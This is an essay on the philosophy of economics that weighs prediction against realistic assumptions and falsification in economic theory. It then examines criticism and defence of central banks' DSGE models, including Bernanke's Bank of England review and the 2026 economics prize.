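In *The Philosophy of Economics*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007) argues that even if economists want only good predictions, a theory's past predictions are not the only evidence worth having. Someone buying a used car cares only about how it will drive, but a sensible buyer still has a mechanic inspect it, because a test drive covers only a few miles and may not reveal worn brakes.

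A theory's record covers only some of the predictions economists will use it to make. Suppose a wage equation assumes that workers always expect 2% inflation and add it to their pay claims, when they actually expect whatever inflation has recently been. While inflation stays between 1% and 3%, the false assumption causes errors of no more than 1 percentage point. If inflation rises to 8%, the equation will underpredict wage growth by 6 points. Economists would find no warning of this in the equation's record from the low-inflation years, but they would find one in a survey of workers' expectations.

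In a 1963 comment that Hausman reprints, the economist Herbert Simon argued that unrealistic assumptions are acceptable when actual conditions come close enough to them, and that an economist can find out how close only by examining the assumptions. Galileo could ignore air resistance, for example, because some falling objects behave almost as they would in a vacuum. Simon also doubted that Friedman's favourite theory had passed the test of prediction, because nobody had observed whether firms charge the prices that maximise profits. An observer would first have to work out what those prices are.

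Friedman could reply that only predictions show whether an approximation is close enough. He allowed that surveys of managers might help economists revise a theory after its predictions fail. But this concedes much of Hausman's argument, because an economist who waits for the failure learns about the faulty part too late. Hausman grants that a long record makes inspecting a theory's parts less necessary. Friedman's rule is therefore reasonable for routine forecasts in settled conditions but poor for an untried policy, which has no record to consult.

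### Falsification in practice

Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, complained in *The Methodology of Economics* (1980) that economists profess falsification but seldom practise it. They say a theory must risk refutation, but when its predictions fail, they adjust a minor assumption and keep the theory. Wade Hands, in a chapter of Hausman's anthology, reports that Blaug's critics mostly accept this description but disagree with him about whether economists should try harder to practise falsification.

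Bruce Caldwell, a historian of economics, argued that economists could not meet the standard of strict falsification even if they tried. To test whether people buy less of a product when its price rises, an economist has to assume that tastes and expectations about future prices have stayed the same. Nobody can measure tastes separately from what people buy, so when the prediction fails, the economist cannot tell whether the theory or the assumption was wrong. This leaves the Duhem–Quine problem without a practical solution. Hands concludes that strict falsification "would virtually destroy all existing economic theory".

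Hands adds two difficulties. Economic theory often predicts only the direction of a change, so a useless theory will be right about half the time and has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four independent predictions right. Economists also usually have to choose between theories that have both failed some test. A rule to reject refuted theories does not help a finance ministry decide which of two refuted models to use in preparing a budget. Popper tried to define which of two false theories is closer to the truth, but admitted that he had not succeeded.

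Caldwell's argument refutes the rule that economists should reject a theory after one failed prediction. But it does not excuse every economist who ignores a failure, because auxiliary assumptions can sometimes be tested. Random assignment made most of these assumptions harmless in the Mexican school experiment, and Blanchard and Leigh could check several rival explanations for the IMF's errors. Where such designs exist, economists can say in advance which result would make them change which part of a model, and Blaug's complaint against those who refuse is fair.

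### New facts or patches

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper in London, accepted that scientists protect their central ideas. He proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by how it changes. Each programme has a "hard core" that its researchers do not question. In mainstream economics this might include the idea that people do the best they can within their constraints. Researchers instead revise a "protective belt" of surrounding assumptions when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only accommodate known failures.

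The Phillips curve shows how this works. In the 1960s many economists treated it as a fixed relationship in which a given unemployment rate went with a given rate of inflation. Late in that decade Friedman and Edmund Phelps changed it to

inflation = expected inflation − k × (unemployment − normal unemployment)

The revision had a new implication. Once people expect higher inflation, as in the earlier example of Lucas's critique, the same unemployment rate goes with more inflation than before. In the United States, unemployment was 5.7% in 1963 and 5.9% in 1971, but inflation rose from 1.3% to 4.4%. The oil shocks make the larger rises later in the 1970s weaker evidence, but the rise by 1971 came before them. The revision was progressive by Lakatos's standard.

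The next revision looked more like a patch. Many economists had assumed that people expect inflation to equal last year's figure. After the financial crisis, US unemployment stayed about 4 points above normal for four years. With k = 0.25 and inflation starting at 2%, the equation gives inflation of 1%, 0%, −1% and −2% for those years. Actual inflation, excluding food and energy, fell to about 1% in 2010 and was back at 2% by 2012. After seeing this outcome, economists responded that people now expected inflation to stay near the central bank's 2% target, which changes the equation's result to a steady 1%.

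But the revision also had a new implication, that inflation can fall after a shock without a long period of high unemployment if expectations stay near 2%. In June 2022, with US inflation at 9.1%, Lawrence Summers estimated that controlling it would take about two years of 7.5% unemployment. A year later, inflation was 3.0% and unemployment was 3.6%, the same as before. The revision had looked degenerating in 2012 but looked rather better in 2023, though the success is partial because falling energy prices explain part of the drop in inflation.

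This reversal points to a weakness in Lakatos's standard, which sets no deadline for a programme to start predicting new facts, so a defender can always ask for more time. Hands also finds that predictions of new facts are rare in the history of economics. Much of what economists regard as progress is explaining familiar facts with fewer assumptions, which does not count as progress under Lakatos's standard.

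### Economics as an inexact science

John Stuart Mill had earlier given prediction a smaller role. In an 1836 essay, which Hausman reprints, he argued that economists cannot discover laws by comparing outcomes. To find out whether trade restrictions make a nation poorer, they would need two nations that differed in their trade restrictions but in nothing else that affects wealth, and no such pair exists. He thought they should instead start with what they know about human motives, chiefly that people want more wealth for less effort, and deduce what follows.

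Mill thought the conclusions of economic theory were true "in the abstract". To apply them, economists have to allow for "disturbing causes", as an engineer allows for friction. Anyone who knew all the causes at work in a case could predict the result, but economists rarely know them all.

In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, Hausman argues that the axioms of economics, such as that people can rank their options and choose the one they prefer, are inexact laws, which hold only when nothing interferes. Confidence in the theory comes mainly from confidence in these axioms, so when a prediction fails, economists should usually change the model and keep the axioms. Unlike Blaug, Hausman thinks economists' practice is mostly sound and that they should stop preaching falsification.

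Evidence can count against the axioms even though something always interferes, because economists can test whether the interference explains the exceptions. Suppose the price of bread rises in 100 towns, and people buy less of it in 70 and more in 30. A defender of the law of demand says that incomes must have risen in those 30. If so, the exceptions should be concentrated where incomes rose. Suppose incomes rose in 40 towns. Finding 28 exceptions there and 2 among the other 60 towns would support the defender's explanation. Finding 12 and 18 would refute it, because the exceptions would then be equally common in both groups. In the 1992 first edition of his book, Hausman required something similar of inexact laws. Economists must usually be able to identify what interfered, and allowing for it must make the law more reliable.

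Experiments can also test the axioms directly. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people prefer a gamble with a near-certain small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to give up the second. Someone with a single consistent ranking would not do this. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result was an artefact, but reported in 1979 that it persisted under their controls. Hausman acknowledges that such experiments refute many fundamental claims of mainstream economics if those claims are taken as exact. His view holds only if the axioms are still good approximations in the markets economists study.

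Successful predictions about markets give only limited support to the axioms of rational choice. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that the law of demand, that demand falls when prices rise, holds even if consumers choose at random from what they can afford. If households with £100 each spend a random share of it on bread, averaging half, they buy an average of 50 loaves each at £1 a loaf and 25 at £2.

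Mill wanted economists to compare their conclusions with events. He warned that a discrepancy often reveals a neglected cause, and sometimes that "the basis itself of our whole argument is insufficient". On the inexact view, though, a poor inflation forecast is weak evidence against the axioms, because so many other assumptions go into it. Those assumptions also make plausible axioms weak evidence that a forecast will be right, so economists who blame them for a failed forecast cannot consistently recommend a model on the strength of its axioms alone.

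### Whether economics has improved

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg and Tyler Curtain argued in the New York Times in 2013 that economics lacks the most important feature of a science, "a record of improvement in predictive range and accuracy". Noah Smith, then a finance professor, replied in a column carried by The Korea Herald that people who say this have looked only at recessions. He cited the BART railway, Google's auctions of advertising space and the "gravity model" of trade as successes.

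BART is a weaker example than Smith suggests, because he quotes the adjusted figures. The gravity model is stronger. In its simplest form it is

trade between A and B = G × (GDP of A × GDP of B) ÷ distance

where G is a constant, so trade doubles if either economy doubles in size and halves if the distance doubles. The formula fits trade among most countries fairly well. However, Tinbergen and others were using it in the early 1960s, well before economists had a satisfactory theory of why it works. It shows that econometric equations can predict, but says less for economic theory.

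Smith's list of successes is also only a partial answer to the charge, because it does not show that prediction has improved. Economists can clearly predict more kinds of things than they could in 1950, when they had no comparable methods for forecasting how many commuters would take a train or how bidders would respond to the rules of an auction. It is less clear that forecasts for whole economies have become more accurate, and Smith concedes that economists are still looking for their first big success in predicting booms and busts. Weather forecasters have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, so a five-day forecast is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. Professional forecasts of economic growth, by contrast, still contain little information beyond two to four quarters.

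Spanos suggests that progress has been slow because economists have mostly used data to put numbers on theories they already presumed true, so the theories had little chance of failing and errors led to few corrections. He calls mainstream theories "invariably unreliable predictors", which is too strong given the successes above, but his explanation fits macroeconomics well. Smith observes that economists now publish far more empirical work, and that theory makes up less than a fifth of papers in the leading journals. He also rejects the defence that a theory need only provide a framework for thinking, because without evidence nobody can tell a good framework from a bad one.

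### Open systems

Tony Lawson, a Cambridge economist, argues that economists who seek better forecasts misunderstand what kind of thing an economy is. A regularity of the form "whenever X happens, Y follows" requires a closed system, in which nothing outside interferes and the parts always respond in the same way. Experimenters create closed systems in laboratories, but such systems are rare elsewhere. Gravity acts on a falling leaf as it does on a stone, yet nobody can predict where the leaf will land. Lawson thinks economists should look for underlying causes instead of regularities among events.

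In *Mainstream economics*, Syll (2023) uses this argument against models that hold "other things equal". Such a model describes an imaginary closed economy, and conclusions about it need not carry over to the real one. Syll also denies that economists can get closer to reality by adding causes one at a time, as Mill proposed, because that works only if the causes' effects can be added together. The fiscal multiplier supports his point. If spending cuts do more damage when interest rates are near zero, an economist cannot estimate the effects of cuts and of interest rates separately and then add them. Syll concludes that economists can establish only tendencies, some more general than others.

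Syll (2026), in *Why economics is an impossible science*, quotes another argument, that the conditions that determine the economy are "exogenous" rather than economic. This rules out forecasting from economics alone, but not conditional predictions, such as what a given rise in oil prices will do to inflation. Similarly, an engineer can know what load a bridge will bear without predicting the traffic.

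Openness is also a matter of degree. An auction is nearly closed because its rules fix what bidders may do, which helps explain why economists predict auctions better than recessions. Random assignment makes the effect of a policy visible even though the system stays open. Lawson's own method is to look for surprising differences between similar cases and ask what caused them, which is similar to comparing villages with and without a school subsidy.

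An open system can still be predictable. The atmosphere, like the economy, is open to outside influences such as heat from the oceans and ash from volcanoes. Forecasters can still predict it several days ahead because the equations that govern the air do not change and because they measure its present state in great detail. Keynes identified a more serious obstacle for economics, which is that the relationships themselves may change.

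### Sciences that explain more than they forecast

Defenders of economics sometimes compare it with seismology. Seismologists understand that earthquakes happen because plates of the earth's crust push past each other, and the rock along a fault bends and stores energy until the fault slips. But they cannot say on what day it will slip. At Parkfield in California, moderate earthquakes had come about every 22 years since 1857, and in 1985 seismologists gave a 95% probability that the next would arrive before 1993. It came in 2004, but nobody concluded from the failed forecast that the theory of faults was wrong.

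The comparison does show that a science can be sound without forecasting individual events. It also shows why Friedman's broad definition of prediction is useful. Evolutionary biologists cannot forecast which species will exist in a million years, but they can predict what lies in unexplored rock. Other fossils suggested that fish with the beginnings of limbs lived about 375 million years ago, so Neil Shubin and his colleagues searched Arctic rocks of about that age and found one in 2004.

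Seismologists are better able than economists to check an explanation separately from the forecast. They use satellites to measure tectonic plates moving a few centimetres a year, and laboratory tests to measure how much stress rock can take before it breaks. Economists have no equally direct way to measure what people expect or prefer, and rival theories often explain the same recession equally well.

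Seismologists also have regularities that last. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, a pattern stable enough across regions and decades to support useful probabilities. In 2014, for example, the US Geological Survey and its partners put the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area within thirty years at 72%. Since 2007 an international project has kept a record of how well such forecasts match later earthquakes. Economic coefficients are less durable, partly because people, unlike geological faults, react to policies and forecasts.

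Seismology and economics also have to answer different questions. Engineers who write building codes need the probability of strong shaking over fifty years, which seismologists can estimate without predicting when an earthquake will happen. A central bank setting interest rates needs to know roughly what inflation will be in two years, and explaining inflation afterwards is too late for that decision.

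## The dispute over the models central banks use

Many central banks use DSGE models, although these seldom forecast much better than simple statistical models. Economists have argued since the 2008 financial crisis about whether this forecasting record counts against them. The argument revived in October 2026, when two economists who helped develop the theory behind the models won the economics prize.

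### Three equations and three shocks

The simplest model of the kind central banks use has one equation for household spending, one for prices and one for the interest rate. Let x be the percentage gap between output and its normal level, π the gap between inflation and a 2% target, and i the gap between the interest rate and its normal level. E marks what people in year t expect.

x(t) = E x(t+1) − σ × [i(t) − E π(t+1)] + g(t)

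π(t) = β × E π(t+1) + κ × x(t) + u(t)

i(t) = φ × π(t) + v(t)

The spending equation describes a household that can save and borrow freely. When the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) rises, saving earns more, so the household spends less now relative to what it plans to spend next year. The coefficient σ measures how strongly the household reacts. The model uses one such household, called a representative agent, to represent everybody.

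In the price equation, only some firms, chosen at random, can change their prices in a given year. Those firms set prices based on the costs they expect to face until they can next change prices. Inflation therefore depends on expected inflation and, through κ, on output, because costs rise with output. In the last equation, the central bank raises its interest rate by φ points for each point of inflation above the target.

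The shocks g, u and v cover everything else, such as a sudden wish to save, a jump in energy costs or an unusual decision by the central bank. Suppose σ = 1, β = 1, κ = 0.2 and φ = 1.5, and higher energy costs raise u to 2 for one year. People expect everything to be normal the next year, so x = −1.5π and π = 0.2 × (−1.5π) + 2, which gives π = 1.5 and inflation of 3.5%. The table compares this with a shock that fades by half each year.

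| Inflation, % | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock lasts one year | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shock halves each year | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

All the persistence in the second row comes from the shock. If inflation lasts longer than the equations imply, the modeller can assume that the shock lasted longer. Larger models include some inertia of their own, for instance by assuming that households are slow to change their spending habits.

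The shocks also let the model fit any past figure. If output is normal and firms expect 2% inflation, the shock u must have been 3 if inflation was 5%, and −1 if it was 1%. With as many shocks as data series, a model can reproduce all the past data exactly. The data can still show that the model is wrong, because the modeller also assumes that the new part of each shock is unpredictable. If u were positive whenever unemployment had been low the year before, something would be missing from the price equation.

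### Judging the models by responses to policy

The models start from households and firms because of Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. In a 1980 article, *Methods and Problems in Business Cycle Theory*, Lucas described a model as an artificial economy in which economists can try out policies that would be too costly to try on a real one. He proposed testing it with shocks whose effects on real economies are already fairly well known. The more of these effects a model reproduces, he argued, the more we can trust its results on harder questions. On this view, a missed forecast does not necessarily count against a model.

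Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt made a similar defence in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They argued that economists need a model to compare policies because they can't experiment on whole economies. Economists check the model against the estimated effects of particular shocks, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, and against data on individual households and firms. Clear disagreement with either would count against the model. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt accepted that the models in use before 2008 missed the crisis, but blamed a wider failure among economists and regulators to see how vulnerable lightly regulated lenders had become.

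This standard is demanding if economists apply it, and the three equations fail one such test. Suppose the central bank promises to cut the real interest rate by 1 point for a single year, ten years from now, and to keep it normal until then. The spending equation implies that output rises by 1% immediately and stays there until the cut ends. Each of those 11 years adds 0.2 points to inflation today, for a total of 2.2 points. The same cut made today would add only 0.2. Hardly anyone believes that the promise would raise current inflation eleven times as much as an immediate cut.

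Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson of the New York Fed drew attention to this "forward guidance puzzle" in 2012. Alisdair McKay, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson showed in 2016 that the effect is much smaller if households may lose income and can't borrow freely. Economists therefore traced the failure to a specific fault in the spending equation without waiting for a bad forecast.

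Lucas used a weaker defence in *The Economist* in 2009. Two years earlier Frederic Mishkin, a Federal Reserve governor, had presented simulations in which a large fall in house prices did limited damage. Lucas replied that they showed what to expect "conditional on a crisis not occurring". The simulations came from an older type of model, but the same defence could be made of a DSGE model. The condition is as loose as the OBR's assumption that there will be no shocks, and it excuses the model's errors in a crisis, when policymakers most needed the model.

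### Romer on imaginary shocks

In *The Trouble With Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer, who won the Nobel prize in economics two years later, objected that the shocks in these models are names for things nobody has observed. He illustrated this by renaming them as a troll that makes random changes to everyone's wages, a gremlin that does the same to prices, and "phlogiston" that makes given inputs produce more. A modeller who attributes a recession to such forces names its cause without explaining it.

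The label given to a shock can also affect the policy advice. V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan pointed out in 2009 that the wage shock in a leading model could be a rise in workers' bargaining power or a fall in their wish to work. If bargaining power has risen, the lost output is wasteful and policymakers have a reason to offset it. If people have chosen more leisure, policymakers should not intervene. The model fits the data equally well under both interpretations.

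Romer also argued that modellers get many of their results from coefficients they have fixed by assumption. The price equation shows why they have to fix some. With β = 1, its slope is

κ = γ × (1 − θ)² ÷ θ

where θ is the share of firms that keep their old price in a given year and γ is the percentage by which costs rise when output rises by 1%. If data on output and inflation give κ = 0.2, then θ could be 0.5 and γ 0.4, or θ could be 0.8 and γ 4. The data can't separate the two, so the modeller has to choose one before estimating the other. Many modellers instead specify a range of likely values and let the data adjust it, but if the data contain little information, the answer stays close to the starting range. Romer cited work by Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams, who started from different ranges and got different estimates.

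Evidence from outside the model can sometimes settle the matter. Nakamura and Steinsson found in 2008 that US consumer prices typically last 8 to 11 months, excluding temporary sales. That rules out θ = 0.8, which implies that prices last five years on average. Romer's criticism is strongest where no such measurement exists, as with most of the shocks.

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested the widely used model that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. They simulated centuries of data from the model and used them to estimate its coefficients. The estimates were poor, even though the model was exactly true of those data. They then swapped the real data series at random, so that, for example, hours worked might be entered as inflation and investment as hours worked. The fit was often only slightly worse, and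 in a large percentage of cases it improved, even on data not used for estimation.

If the equations described how firms set prices and how people choose their hours, mislabelling the data should have ruined the fit. The result suggests that much of the fit comes from shocks flexible enough to follow almost any series. McDonald and Shalizi also write that vector autoregressions forecast much better than DSGE models. This is an overstatement, since the two were about equally accurate in several of the records above, but their swapping test doesn't depend on it.

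In Minford's experiment, indirect inference usually rejected a DSGE model whose coefficients were 5% wrong, which seems to conflict with the previous finding. Both findings can be true if errors in some coefficients offset errors in others, so that quite different sets of coefficients produce nearly the same data.

Romer most trusted evidence from deliberate changes in policy. After 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply. US unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, and inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983. By this standard, a model in which monetary policy barely affects output is wrong, however well it fits the data. The episode is stronger evidence against earlier models, in which prices adjust immediately and money hardly matters, than against the three equations above.

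### Solow and the single household

Robert Solow raised a different objection in testimony to a US House committee in July 2010. He said DSGE models failed the "smell test" because they treat an economy as one person carrying out a rational long-term plan. Real economies contain workers, employers, lenders and borrowers whose interests conflict. Solow welcomed modellers' efforts to add sticky prices and other imperfections, but thought the basic story had stayed the same.

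For Solow, evidence about people's circumstances and motives could therefore count against a model, whatever its forecasting record. Examining that evidence is like Hausman's mechanic looking under the bonnet. A smell test is a poor way to settle a dispute, however, because economists disagree about which assumptions fail it. It becomes more useful when someone works out what the suspicious assumption implies.

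Later research did so for the single household. In the three-equation model, a cut in interest rates raises spending mainly by giving the household a reason to spend sooner. In 2018, Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante built a model with many households, some of which have little cash to spare. In their model, the cut works mostly by raising employment and pay, which gives people more to spend. The two models can predict the same total spending while differing on whose spending rises and why, and surveys of households can help decide between them.

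Chari, who testified at the same hearing, said that "there is no other game in town". In his view, economists can tell any interesting and coherent story in a DSGE model. If so, no observation can refute DSGE models as a class, just as no observation can refute the use of equations. Solow's criticism applies to the assumption of a single household, which modellers can replace, so critics and defenders need to say which version of the model they are arguing about.

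### Different models for different purposes

Olivier Blanchard took a position between these two sides in *Do DSGE Models Have a Future?* (2016), calling the models seriously flawed but worth improving. He considered their assumptions "profoundly at odds with what we know about consumers and firms", particularly far-sighted households and a price equation that makes inflation adjust too easily. He also found the usual ways of choosing coefficients unconvincing.

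In a later article, *On the Future of Macroeconomic Models* (2018), Blanchard distinguished five types of model. Foundational models make a deep theoretical point, DSGE models explore how several mechanisms interact, policy models help governments choose policies, toy models give a quick first answer, and forecasting models aim to predict accurately. Evidence against one type may not matter for another. A forecasting model fails if a rival predicts better, but a policy model also has to match how the economy has responded to policy. For a DSGE model, evidence that households or firms behave differently from its assumptions would be more serious than a missed forecast.

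Using different models for different tasks is sensible, but it makes a model's failures easier to excuse. A central bank could excuse its DSGE model's poor forecasts because it uses another model for forecasting, and excuse the DSGE model's poor policy advice because staff had adjusted it. The models are testable under this arrangement only if the bank says in advance what each one is for.

### What Bernanke found at the Bank of England

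Bernanke's *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) describes COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, as a larger model of the same type as the three equations, with 18 data series. Its designers fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2%, which pulls simulated inflation back to the target. Bernanke reported that COMPASS tended to predict too quick a return to normal, as in the first row of the table above.

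By 2024 the staff no longer used COMPASS to predict the effects of changes in interest rates. They instead used a model of separate sectors with less theory in it, and used COMPASS mainly to combine the results of other models and keep the accounts consistent. This weakens the defence that DSGE models exist to compare policies, because the Bank had stopped relying on its own to do that. It doesn't refute the defence in general, since COMPASS was one medium-sized model that the Bank had not maintained well, and Bernanke notes that other central banks have used DSGE models successfully.

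Bernanke treated forecasts as tests of how well policymakers understand the economy, and saw repeated misses in one direction as an especially strong sign that their model needs rethinking. He found that the Bank's routines weakened this test. Staff made small changes to the previous forecast to produce each new one, and judgements accumulated that could "paper over problems with the models". He recommended replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS, dropping the assumption that long-run expectations always stay at the target, and regularly investigating errors that unexpected energy prices or interest rates could not explain.

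Bernanke was more lenient about the Bank of England's forecast misses, because other forecasters had done about as badly. The Bank's errors for inflation one year ahead had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the consensus. He concluded that global shocks were mostly responsible, and that any faults in the models were common to central banks generally. We can't determine from this comparison how much each contributed. If most forecasters rely on similar ideas about inflation, they will miss together whether the cause is an unforeseeable shock or a shared mistake.

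### Baselines, scenarios and published errors

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. It has since published the forecast evaluation described earlier, along with the code, and plans to repeat the exercise. It has also changed the assumption in its policy models about how quickly interest rates take effect. The central forecast is now only a "reasonable baseline" and comes with more analysis of risks and alternative policies.

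The new label makes the forecast harder to refute. Baselines of 2% and 3% might both be reasonable, so an outcome of 4% would not show that anyone's belief was wrong. Members can also accept a baseline and still disagree about what to do. In February 2026 the committee split 5–4 over whether to hold the interest rate at 3.75% or cut it. In a response published in King's College London's *The Bernanke Review*, Jack Meaning of Barclays suggested giving the forecast to the staff, which would at least make one group answerable for it.

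Scenarios can make the models easier to test. Suppose the baseline puts inflation at 2.5% next year, and a scenario in which energy prices are 20% higher puts it at 3.3%. The Bank has then predicted that the higher energy prices would add 0.8 points to inflation. If energy prices do rise by 20% and inflation is 5%, the Bank can't attribute the remaining 1.7 points to energy prices, though other shocks might still explain them. This test works only if the Bank publishes the scenario's numbers beforehand and says which model produced them.

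The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* includes a 17-page annex of policy simulations, which bring the models closer to the task Lucas had in mind. The simulations are harder to check than an energy scenario because the committee follows only one interest-rate path, and nobody observes what would have happened on the others. An evaluator can still compare the simulated effect of a rate change with estimates from past changes, and see whether the Bank revises the simulated effect from one report to the next.

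The evaluation says that forecast accuracy is "not the only or most relevant metric", and that the committee should be judged by whether it sets policy well enough to meet the inflation target. That is a fair way to judge the committee, but it doesn't test the models. Inflation might return to 2% because energy prices fell, or because the committee sensibly ignored its models. The Bank's central forecast has become harder to refute, but the models behind it have become easier to examine, which on balance matters more for their scientific standing.

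### The 2026 economics prize

On 12 October 2026, Robert Hall of Stanford University and Michael Woodford of Columbia University won the economics prize "for microeconomic foundations of macroeconomic stabilisation". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026), older Keynesian models seemed to stop working during the oil crises of the 1970s. The laureates rebuilt such models from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms. Timo Boppart, a member of the prize committee, said that Hall worked on consumption, and that Woodford studied how firms set prices and combined the pieces (Xinhua, *Why the 2026 Nobel Prize in Economics honors scholars tackling economic shocks*, 2026).

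The press release calls the models "extremely helpful" in dealing with downturns but doesn't mention their forecasting accuracy. Supporting the claim that they helped requires a comparison with the decisions central banks would have made using other models. The wide use of DSGE models shows that central banks find them helpful, but a bank can keep a model for purposes other than predicting the effects of policy, as COMPASS illustrates.

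Hall is best known for an unusually bold prediction he made in 1978. He showed that if households look ahead and can borrow and save freely, only news should change their spending. A pay rise announced in January and paid from June should raise spending in January, with no further jump in June. Hall found that past income did little to predict changes in consumption, as the theory implied, but that past share prices helped somewhat.

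A tax rebate in 2001 provided a much better test. The US government announced the payments in advance and sent them out over several weeks, in an order based on digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles reported in 2006 that households spent 20% to 40% of the money on non-durable goods in the three months in which it arrived. Under Hall's theory, the arrival of money that people already expected should not have changed their spending. Many later models therefore include households that spend what they receive. Blaug complained that economists seldom change an important assumption after a clear prediction fails, but in this case they did.

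The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also credits the models with showing that governments and central banks can steer the economy by announcing their plans. The direction of this effect is plausible, and central banks rely on it. But the simplest version of the model gets its size wrong, as the example of promising a rate cut in ten years' time shows.

Noah Smith, who defended economics against the charge that it doesn't predict, called the award "long overdue" in *A Nobel for New Keynesian macro, at last!* (2026). One of several critical responses, Naked Keynesianism's *The "Nobel" Prize for the Counter-Revolution in Macroeconomics* (2026), rejects the idea of a natural interest rate that the central bank should steer towards, and objects to the minor role the models gave government spending. This natural rate is the "normal" level in the three equations. Nobody observes it, so if the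 economy booms when interest rates look high, a modeller can conclude that the natural rate has risen. Romer's complaint about shocks also applies to the natural rate.

Francesco Lamperti and Andrea Roventini argue in *A Nobel Prize for Being Wrong* (Jacobin, 2026) that central banks' models contributed to an illusion of stability that blinded policymakers before 2008. Most of the models lacked a realistic banking sector, so they could not have predicted a banking crisis. Determining whether they also made policymakers complacent would require historical evidence of what officials read and believed at the time.

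Syll (2026), in *‘Nobel Prize’ models*, dismisses the prizewinning work as "representative agent" models that are "unsellable and totally useless". In *Econometric forecasting* (2014), he went further than Solow, arguing that economies have no stable causal relationships for a model to capture, even at the level of individual tastes and technology. If he is right, replacing the single representative household with many different ones won't help, because the new coefficients will be no more stable than the old ones.

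Syll takes the poor record of econometric forecasts as evidence that no economic relationship is stable. But location shifts can also produce a poor record, so the record can't establish his claim. British money demand in the 1980s counts against it, because that relationship kept its coefficients through a large upheaval. Syll also quotes Ragnar Frisch, a founder of econometrics, who doubted that economists could predict the whole economy but saw more promise in working out where a given policy would probably lead. Lucas and Christiano want a DSGE model to do much the same.
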